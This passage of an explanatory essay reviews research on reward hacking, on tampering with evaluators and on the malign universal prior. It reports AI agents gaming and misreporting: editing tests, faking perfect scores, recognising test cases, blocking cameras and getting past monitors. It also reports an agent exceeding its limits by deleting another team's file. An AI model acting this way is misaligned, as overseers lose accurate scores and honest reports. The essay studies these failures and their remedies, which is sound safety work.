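The danger is most direct when the goal's definition contains a search for simple explanations. Christiano's 2012 definition identifies a person, H, by searching for a model that explains some brain data, and QACI locates Marta by weighing hypotheses about the universe. If the wrong hypothesis wins, the AI may reason flawlessly but pursue somebody else's goal. Xu makes a similar point about using the universal prior as a last resort to build a utility function for the entire future. Every simulated civilisation able to influence such an important decision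 would have reason to try.

### Changing the prior

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent locates itself in the world by its own source code, so its hypotheses need no bridge rules. Kosoy says this removes the enormous advantage of hostile hypotheses, though the hypotheses themselves remain. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, which would keep an AI from believing it was in a simulation when its users had no reason to believe that. In her conversation with Filan, she said she hoped to prove this conjecture.

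Christiano was not convinced that removing bridge rules would be enough. In the discussion of Xu's post, he and Kosoy considered confidence thresholds, under which an AI pauses unless its plausible hypotheses agree. If the AI ignores any hypothesis with less than a billionth of the weight, the honest one has to be within about 30 bits of the hostile ones to be considered. Christiano doubted that physicalism alone would bring it that close. Kosoy asked what a hostile hypothesis would still explain better once only the laws of physics were left to explain, though she accepted that there might be something. If simulators turned out to prefer universes with exactly our physical constants, a physicalist AI would have good evidence for a simulation, and she thought it would be right to take that possibility seriously.

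Designers could instead use a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs. This should count against a universe that has to evolve life before it makes any useful predictions. But Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs can be malign too, since a quick search may find and run a slower program with aims of its own. Designers could also use detailed historical data to choose the exact version of the prior, so that no civilisation can tell in advance whether it will be favoured. This fails if some civilisations can simulate our history accurately or coordinate with one another.

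An AI could also weigh hypotheses by what is at stake in each. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, where its choice affects only one simulated town, worth 1 unit. If it is in the real world, its choice affects a future worth a million units. Weighted by probability, the simulation counts for about 1 unit and the real world for 1,000, so the AI should act as though its surroundings are real. Simulators could try to counter this by promising higher stakes in their own universe. Christiano also thought that an AI would become vulnerable again if it had to learn its values from its experiences, for example by modelling a person. A goal-program with a fixed text has an advantage here, unless the text requires the AI to find the person by induction.

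### Would such an attack work?

The whole argument seems to conflict with a standard result, included in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, that the universal prior predicts any computable process accurately after enough observations. In another review of Xu's post, John Wentworth used such guarantees to argue that simulated agents cannot keep lying, since every false prediction reduces their weight. The guarantees fail when the world depends on the predictor's output, and he expected a good theory of embedded agents to deal with both this failure and the lying agents. Christiano answered that the agents can be honest whenever someone will check and lie only in important cases where no feedback arrives. Predicting R's result is such a case if the AI has to act before R finishes.

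Another objection is that the simulated agents may be unable to send a chosen message, because nothing inside their world shows which part of it a program reads as output, or whether a given change there would come out as a 0 or a 1. Defenders of the argument reply that the agents only have to guess better than chance, because the honest program also has to pick out one camera from a whole universe.

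The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the agents could plan the attack. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so agents living inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it, even though they can influence it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical method would favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe is very slow, so the agents inside it couldn't influence that method.

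One reply compares the agents to an expert on a government panel of ten. The expert can guess which signals of competence the government will trust, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government. This shows that rough understanding is sometimes enough for manipulation, but not that it is enough here, where the agents have to match a long record of observations exactly before they can gain anything by lying.

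In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to accept that the universal prior is flawed because it doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth still thinks it probably isn't malign in practice, because an attack depends on several conditions. The attackers' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. The victim has to be able to reason about all this. Its belief in the simulation should also weaken each time an important moment passes without interference.

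Christiano himself has written that the problem is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". An AI whose best hypotheses contain agents much cleverer than itself is using its computing power badly, and its designers would want to avoid that anyway. This is reassuring about systems that learn by practical methods, but less so about an AI whose goal is defined in terms of the universal prior, because it can't replace the prior with a faster and safer one without changing its goal.

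## Do present AI systems tamper with the programs that score them, and what reduces it?

Developers trained the AI systems that researchers have tested so far, in part, by rewarding work that satisfied a scoring program, and testers then asked the systems to satisfy similar programs. The results can show how often such systems interfere with a program that scores them, and what makes them do it less. Because none of these systems had an exact program like P or W as its goal, the results can't show how an AI would behave if it cared only about a high score from P, or only about W running.

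Most of the systems are language models working as agents, which can run commands and edit files. In a typical task, the model writes software that is scored by tests, which are small programs that run the software and check what it does. Researchers call an undeserved success on such a task "reward hacking", or cheating. A model can cheat by altering the evaluator, for example by editing the tests, much as the town's AI might overwrite P. It can also exploit the evaluator without altering it, as the AI did when it built clinics without doctors.

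An agent that looks up a leaked answer also leaves the evaluator intact, because the answer is correct and should pass the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real setting the task imitates.

### From taught cheating to untaught cheating

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), an early study of tampering by language models, trained models in simple settings that were easy to game, then moved them to more complex ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that these models sometimes changed both their reward function and the code that trained them, which brought high rewards and helped them escape detection. This shows that a model can go from small exploits to altering its evaluator. But the researchers had rewarded the small exploits on purpose, so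 the study gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

By the following year, leading models were cheating without any such preparation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of these models, mainly OpenAI's o3, by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In one case, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported a perfect score. In another, it returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed almost infinitely fast. Only the interference with the timing was tampering in this second case, because copying the answer exploited the check without altering it.

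METR detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which may have made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to bypassing it. The tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

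o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. After it made one plan to cheat, the testers asked it ten times whether it was following the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks earned money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. METR noted that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against a chess engine they couldn't beat. o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. One of o3's methods was to edit the file that stored the board. This case is harder to classify because the file was both the board and the record of where the pieces stood, so moving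 a piece illegally and falsifying the record were the same act. It still counts as tampering by the test of what the designers assumed, because they assumed that only legal moves would change the position.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

A clever solution is often hard to tell from a cheat. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took ordinary coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4, a test might demand 5, or one test might demand 4 and another 5. The models were to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test, so any model that passed must have cheated.

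The benchmark has 349 tasks based on faults in real software projects and 103 based on short, difficult programming problems. Each task has one version with a wrong expected value and another with two tests that contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the software-project tasks with a wrong value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with a wrong value. These figures are for models that could read and edit the tests and resubmit their work after a failure.

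Models differed in whether they altered the evaluator. When the software-project tests contradicted each other, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they used a wider range of methods. They wrote software that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, software that changed its answer depending on what had happened before, and software that returned an object designed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. This last method leaves the test's text unchanged but stops the test from making a real comparison, so it is more like feeding P a false file than finding a gap in P's formula.

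Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the records of these runs. The Claude models caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software projects. In one case they missed, the cheating model had justified following a wrong test by saying this kept the software compatible with older versions.

### Rates in 2026

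Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network. They were supposed to hack, but only certain targets and within certain rules. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8 per cent.

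Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't targets, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Few of these would change how the evaluator worked, but some came close. During one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

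Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI also found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models they tested cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training evidently matters as well as capability.

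Models differed even more in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

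According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), these rates count agents that tamper with a scorer, but also agents that reach a goal in a way that undermines it or cross a boundary they should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore an upper limit on how often it tampered with a scorer in these scenarios, but the high rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash might include a lot of tampering or very little.

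Figures from outside the laboratory are much less certain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faking a measurement and 45 as tampering with tests, and a complaint can have several labels. Users complained far more often about agents that did more than they were asked to do. But users can report only the cheating they notice, and an agent that successfully tampers with a test may appear to have finished the job.

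### Pursuing a score or repeating a habit?

METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. A model that cheats in an evaluation probably learned to do so during training, where cheating did earn reward. The theory of incentives concerns an agent that works out what would raise its score. A trained model may do that, or it may repeat what earned reward in training, and its behaviour can look the same in either case.

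Some of the evidence suggests that models look for answers out of habit rather than to pursue a score. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that it could reach the answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to read them, although there were none to find. Gui (2026) tested for this behaviour in *Coding or Cheating?* by giving leading models coding problems in an environment that could not leak answers. Nearly every model still looked for them, first in the project's history and then more widely among the computer's files. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" from training environments that do leak answers. However, a model that doesn't know the environment is secure may have good reason to search it, so the attempts alone don't rule out that the model is pursuing a score.

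Gui found most of the attempts on the hardest problems, while Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The results are compatible because Gui's problems have honest solutions, which a model can use if the problem is easy. An impossible task has no honest solution, and a model that understands the software well can find a way to cheat sooner.

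Experiments with groups of agents are harder to explain by the pursuit of a score alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

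Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when the label said "accepted", as an agent pursuing a score would. But most also copied it when the label said "rejected", which would have made little sense if they cared only about acceptance, so they seem to have been imitating what they saw. The behaviour carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid counts any cheat that gets work past an automated check, so these rates don't separate altering the check from exploiting it.

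Even a pure habit of tampering could be dangerous if the model could reach P, but it might need a different remedy. Taking away the advantage of tampering should stop an agent that tampers because it expects to benefit, whereas a habit could persist until further training removed it.

### Locking the tests and rewording the task

The simplest protection is to keep the model away from the program that scores it. Zhong and colleagues measured this and several other changes:

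| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Performance drops |
| Let the model read the tests but not edit them | Stops edits to the tests, but other methods still work | Restores performance |
| Use the strictest instructions, on short problems | GPT-5 falls from 92 to 1 per cent, o3 from over 85 to 33 | No significant difference |
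| Use stricter instructions, on software projects | GPT-5 falls from 66 to 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55 to 50 | Not measured for this change |
| Let the model stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54 to 9 per cent, o3 from 49 to 12, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Relatively small drop |
| Allow no resubmissions | Average falls from 38 to 33 per cent | Average success falls from 83 to 80 per cent |

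Making the tests read-only worked well for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing them. It did not stop a model from writing software that recognised a test, because the model only needs to read the test to do that. Locking P's text would likewise not prevent empty clinics. Hiding the tests prevents more kinds of cheating, but a model that can't see them loses an honest way to check its work.

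The effect of instructions varied a great deal. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The loosest told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict, so some of the apparent cheating under the loosest instructions may have come from a confusing request. But every version forbade changes to the tests and models still made them, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

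Clear instructions also did little to stop o3 from cheating in METR's experiment. The testers added a line to one task telling the model to solve it as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. Under each instruction, the model still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts. When the task came with a story about helping scientists whose results mattered in the real world, it cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. The story was somewhat contrived, and METR could not rule out that the model would behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

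A prohibition may also cover only the tricks that its author thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests for this by planting opportunities to cheat in ordinary computer tasks and automatically detecting whether an agent uses them. The instructions give the agent varying amounts of information about each opportunity, so that exploits the author of a prohibition warned against can be compared with exploits that author didn't anticipate. Designers of a goal-program would care most about the unanticipated exploits, since they can't list everything a more capable AI might try.

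### Changing what cheating means during training

When a model learns to cheat, its other behaviour may change too. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models scored clearly worse on alignment tests from about the time they learned to reward hack, while models that never learned to do so showed no such change. According to InternetUA, a study Anthropic published in August 2026 similarly found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

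One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the description of the task but not the reward. The training instructions present cheating as acceptable or even ask for it, in the hope that the model will learn to cheat because someone requested it, and not learn that it is the sort of system that cheats. In its reward-hacking experiments, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) asked models for solutions that would pass the given test but fail on most other inputs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a scale of five descriptions, which runs from telling the model that cheating is helpful because it reveals weaknesses in the training environment to telling it that only dangerously misaligned AIs cheat in such blatant ways.

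In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to cheat under inoculating instructions were about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Incentives alone can't easily explain this, because telling a model what cheating means doesn't change which actions earn reward. The result suggests that a model also learns something about its own character or situation from the context in which it is rewarded.

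The same work tried to achieve this effect without special instructions, by first training a model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then professed this belief much more often, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but learning to cheat still led it to misbehave more widely.

Inoculation contains the damage that cheating does to the rest of a model's behaviour, but the model still cheats during training. This limits how useful inoculation is for protecting a goal-program, because overwriting P would harm the town just as much if the AI believed it was allowed to.

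### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Years before these tests of language models, researchers at DeepMind tried to remove the reason for tampering from the learning process. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an agent that learns from approval. An overseer rates how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns to take the action with the highest rating at each step. If the agent gets a rating for the action it has just taken, and that action interfered with the ratings, it learns from a rating it has falsified.

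Decoupled approval breaks this connection by having the agent ask about one action while taking another. In its simplest form, each round has four steps:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a and, independently, a query k from its current policy π.
2. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. It receives a rating for k. If δ(s, k) is the overseer's true rating and c(s′) is the error that tampering has introduced, the agent sees d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
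4. It makes k more or less likely in future, according to d:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely.

Suppose the town's AI can either staff a clinic, which the overseer rates at 1, or forge a message from the overseer, which the overseer rates at 0. Forging also adds 10 to the next rating the AI receives. If the AI is rated on the action it takes, it receives 1 for the clinic and 10 for the forgery, so it learns to forge. Suppose instead that it uses decoupled approval and currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is an even chance that it has just forged a message, so forgery raises the rating by 5 on average. The AI receives an average of 6 when it asks about the clinic and 5 when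 it asks about forgery, so it learns to staff the clinic.

This works because the forgery adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, tampering does not affect the average change to the policy. If the forged message read "forgery deserves 10", it would raise only the rating for forgery, and the average would be 5 for that query and 1 for the clinic. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real situations.

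They tested the method in REALab, the simulated world in which the distance between two movable blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
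|---|---|---|
| From ordinary rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| From approval of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| From decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| From true rewards that it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate and reduced the return by about 7 per cent. A second version, based on Q-learning, tampered in 12 per cent of episodes and had a return of 11.9.

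Learning from approval removed most of the tampering. An agent that optimizes only for its next rating has no reason to cross the room to reach a block, and these agents tampered only when they came across one on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the rest. Because the third and fourth agents differ only in which action the rating concerns, this drop is good evidence that the incentive caused the tampering. The language-model studies rarely allow such a clean comparison.

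If designers punish tampering but leave the incentive in place, an agent may learn to tamper undetected. The tampering detector caught every episode that contained tampering when it was tested on an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46 per cent of episodes. METR likewise warns that penalising a language model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests that developers instead use the monitor to find and repair the weakness in the scoring program.

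The overseer in these experiments was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was much more accurate than a person's would be. REALab is also easier than reality in some ways. Kumar and colleagues say it allows only a small range of tampering compared with the real world, and that its feedback blocks are less entangled with the task than people would be. An agent that leaves the blocks alone might still manipulate a clerk it has to work with every day.

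### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An agent can also tamper with how it is scored before it starts the work. Suppose an AI writes the questions for the town's survey in January, works on the town until December, and then gets a score from the answers. If its training gives the January decision credit for the December score, it will learn to write questions that are easy to score well on.

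Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent this by cutting off the later credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of all later rewards. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The AI's January questions then earn only what the overseer thinks of them in January. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

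Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by giving the overseer a misleading argument for its questions.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then bad code that passed them. It had helped to write a weak evaluator rather than altering an existing one. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did much better on a separate set of good tests.

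In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to get past the monitor, without altering it, by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

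The third setting is closest to tampering with P's data. An agent on a small grid with two boxes has to push one of them into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole, earning two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the original researchers' result from their published data for a neural network. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. Under MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases.

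Like the comparison in REALab, these experiments change the incentive but keep the task and the supervision the same, so they support the theory more directly than a high rate of cheating does. In the test-writing experiment, models tried the multi-step trick under both kinds of training, but those trained with MONA had no incentive to keep using it.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens afterwards. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues judged each summary by passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking whether the decision was right. The summariser quickly learned to signal nationality to the copy. In the town, an overseer could bring the problem back the same way by rating the January questions after looking at a trial run of the December survey.

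MONA also can't stop a cheat that needs only one step, such as writing code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. And it keeps a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, expert players mistook one of the program's best moves for a blunder, and an overseer with their judgement would have trained it not to play such moves. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, and developed it for later ones whose plans people might be unable to check.

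The published rates in the camera experiment were measured with an overseer that had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to a blocked camera. In the best run, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The pilot was small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the failures to too little learning. That explanation also weakens the evidence that the learned overseer prevents camera-blocking, because an agent that has barely learned to push a box may not have had time to discover what the camera is for.

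## Could such an AI be built, and what would it cost?

Researchers trained the systems in these experiments by rewarding some of their actions, and whatever aims the systems have came from that process, not from a written goal. But Leake's scheme needs an AI that cares about running exactly the program its designers wrote. A commenter on her 2022 proposal objected that nobody knew how to build such an AI, or one that would follow the goals a program returned. Nobody knew what form those goals should take either, so R's simulated researchers might agree on a rule for judging towns but have no format for returning it.

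### An objective on paper

Kosoy replied that people do know how to build an AI with the goal of running a program, at least very crudely ("to a 0th approximation"). They can use infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent's loss already depends on which programs the universe runs. She added that the theory could also express the goal of following whatever a program returns.

Chess shows how far a crude answer of this kind can be from a working machine. The rule for perfect play is simply to look at every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick the move that guarantees the best result, but no computer can follow it because there are far too many continuations. An AI with the goal of running W, the simulated town, has a harder problem. If its plans have 100 steps with ten options at each, it has 10^100 plans to compare, and for each one it has to work out which computations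 the universe would run. Kosoy and Appel call their theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a decision theory. It defines the right choice for an agent with given beliefs, but a machine of limited size still needs some way to find that choice.

The machine also has to learn about a world much larger than itself. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism began as a way to analyse learning algorithms when the true environment isn't among their hypotheses. That is the right problem to work on, but physicalist agents still lacked learning guarantees in 2025. Even with them, somebody would have to find an algorithm fast enough to compete with neural networks.

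Designers might try to combine the two approaches. A neural network would learn to predict what each plan leads to, and a fixed piece of code would score the predictions by how much of W they contain. Nobody would have to train the AI to pursue W, because the code would supply the goal. But the code has to recognise W in the network's learned model. If the network's model of a data centre represents only whether each server is busy, the code can count only busy servers, and the AI will keep servers busy in the easiest way it can find.

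Few people work on this. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* counts about three full-time researchers on Kosoy's programme and $123,000 of publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. By comparison, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts more than 500 full-time workers on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. Kosoy's programme hasn't ended, since *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to calls for people to mentor, dated February 2025 and January 2026.

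### What rewarding an AI teaches it

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the obvious shortcut, training a neural network and rewarding it for running W, need not produce an agent that wants the reward or wants to run W. The training algorithm uses the reward, which is a number, to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the network may never represent that number.

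Suppose the town's AI receives P's score as a reward, and the score rises each time the AI finds nurses for an empty clinic. Training strengthens whatever made the network notice the empty clinic and look for nurses. When the AI later discovers where the computer stores P's output, it may not want to overwrite it, just as a keen gardener may not want a drug that imitates the pleasure of gardening.

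The results about delusion boxes and reward tampering concern agents defined as maximising a number. If Turner is right, a trained network has that aim only if something in its training produced it, such as successful tampering that earned reward. Wireheading would then be possible but not inevitable. Language models have had many chances to cheat during training, and how often they try to tamper with scoring programs suggests that they learned something from it. Agents that copied even cheats labelled "rejected" fit Turner's account better than the idea that every trained system pursues its score.

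The argument is an equally serious problem for anyone hoping to give an AI the goal of running a program. Suppose that in every training run, a counter on the screen goes up by one whenever the program, W, completes a step. An AI that cares about W, an AI that cares about the counter and an AI that wants to please whoever reads the counter would all behave the same way and get the same reward. Their behavior would differ only once the AI found a way to move the counter without running W, and by then it might be too capable to retrain.

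*Why Agent Foundations?* compares this to people who use condoms. Evolution selected their ancestors for having children, but people came to want something that usually went along with it. The post predicts that a powerful AI would pursue its own learned substitute extremely hard, with bad results. Turner is less sure that imperfect values turn out so badly. He believes that his brother cares about him in an imperfect, human way, and that a future with his brother as a superintelligent dictator would still contain a lot of value for Turner, though it might be bad for other reasons.

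That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants an AI with broadly humane values, but it doesn't help W's designers, who need the AI to care about one exact text. An AI whose goal only roughly matched W might be satisfied with a shortened version.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. Roughly, a clean system has a goal and separate machinery for pursuing it, while a messy one has many drives and habits that together tend in some direction. An execution objective needs a clean system. Turner's picture of training suggests a messy one. So does shard theory, his work with Quintin Pope and others, which treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many learned influences. According to the 2024 review, shard theory has since become mostly a programme of experiments.

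Leake could accept nearly all of this, since she never planned to get her AI by training existing systems. Turner's argument rules out that easier way of carrying out her plan and leaves the harder one, which depends on the missing mathematics.

People who think language models will remain messy have less reason to want Leake's plan. The case for iterative alignment, as Arb Research summarises it, assumes that models learn a broadly human way of dividing up the world and don't contain hidden optimisers with aims of their own. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that some older worries don't apply to language models, and is more hopeful than its author was five years earlier, mainly because of what these models have turned out to be like. It still guesses that only 10 to 20 per cent of the work is done and that the rest won't be finished in time. Leake expects current methods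 to produce strong, coherent agents anyway, in a way that doesn't let anyone choose their goals.

### Who would write the program, and would they ever finish?

The commenter who doubted that anyone could build the outer AI also doubted that anyone could write the goal-program. The most straightforward R would contain uploaded people, but the commenter didn't expect brain scanning to arrive before powerful AI. R would then have to use Leake's elves, which imitate human judgement only roughly.

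The commenter saw a better use for a faithful imitation of a person, if designers had one. In an arrangement called HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, much like the chain of hypothetical Martas in QACI. An AI could take its instructions from this group and act on them in the real town. Leake's scheme might therefore be unnecessary once designers had the imitation it requires.

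More fundamentally, the commenter doubted whether people have a goal of the kind R is supposed to return. Suppose R's researchers favour clinics after 100 years of discussion, clean air after 1,000 years, and after 10,000 years something nobody today would recognise. R has to stop at some point, and the AI outside will then apply to the town whatever rule the researchers favour that year. Running R twice would not reveal the problem, because a deterministic program returns the same answer each time, even if the researchers would have reached a different answer by reading their files in a different order.

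In comments on other posts, Leake grants that people aren't coherent enough to have unchanging ultimate values, since their values drift and they confuse ends with means. But she thinks people should try to work out which of their values are "axiomatic" and then keep those fixed. Views about how to organise society could go on changing, as long as deeper values about how those views ought to change stayed the same. R's researchers could look for these axiomatic values, but they might not find them, and two groups might find different ones.

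### Optimising less

The commenter expected people to end up with a series of stand-ins for their values, each reliable in more situations than the last. P is one such stand-in. It works for towns like those its writers knew, but fails for a town full of clinics without doctors. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure hard enough. An AI with such a stand-in should stay within the situations where the stand-in is reliable and avoid pushing it to extremes, an approach researchers call mild optimisation.

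The best-known version is the quantiliser. Its designers choose a base distribution γ over plans, such as the plans that a competent town clerk might propose, and a fraction q. The AI ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to γ. Its probability of choosing any particular plan a is then at most

γ(a) / q.

It follows that a quantiliser's expected harm, however one measures harm, is at most 1/q times what the clerk would cause.

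Suppose one clerk's plan in a million forges D. Forgery scores 100, so a maximiser always picks it. With q at 1 per cent, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of forging D, and the honest plans in the top 1 per cent might still raise the town from 62 to 68. With q at one in a million, it forges D every time. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes q as a setting that people can adjust to the risk they will tolerate, giving up some capability for more safety. Over a thousand independent decisions, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in each adds up to a total risk of about 10 per cent.

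The LessWrong index *Mild optimization* lists a 2015 post by Jessica Taylor on the bound on harm and a 2018 post by Kosoy on quantilisers that make a series of decisions. It also lists Alex Altair's 2023 question of why quantilisers don't discard the very highest-scoring plans as well. This would help in the town, since forging D scores higher than any honest plan. But the designers would have to know roughly how high honest plans can score, and they might discard a brilliant honest plan too.

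How safe and useful the AI is depends on the base distribution. If some clerks would propose handing the town to a more powerful AI with orders to maximise P, that plan is in the distribution and probably ranks near the top. If a problem needs a plan that a clerk would think of once in a trillion years, the AI won't produce it at any safe value of q.

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes that designers describe a goal in several overlapping ways: the result they want, the kind of plan that should lead to it, and what should follow from it later. The AI stops if some of these descriptions are met and others aren't. A forged D might satisfy "P prints more than 90", but it wouldn't satisfy "fewer people need emergency treatment next winter". This is close to the opposite of writing the goal as one exact program, because the safety comes from many imprecise descriptions that are unlikely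 to fail together.

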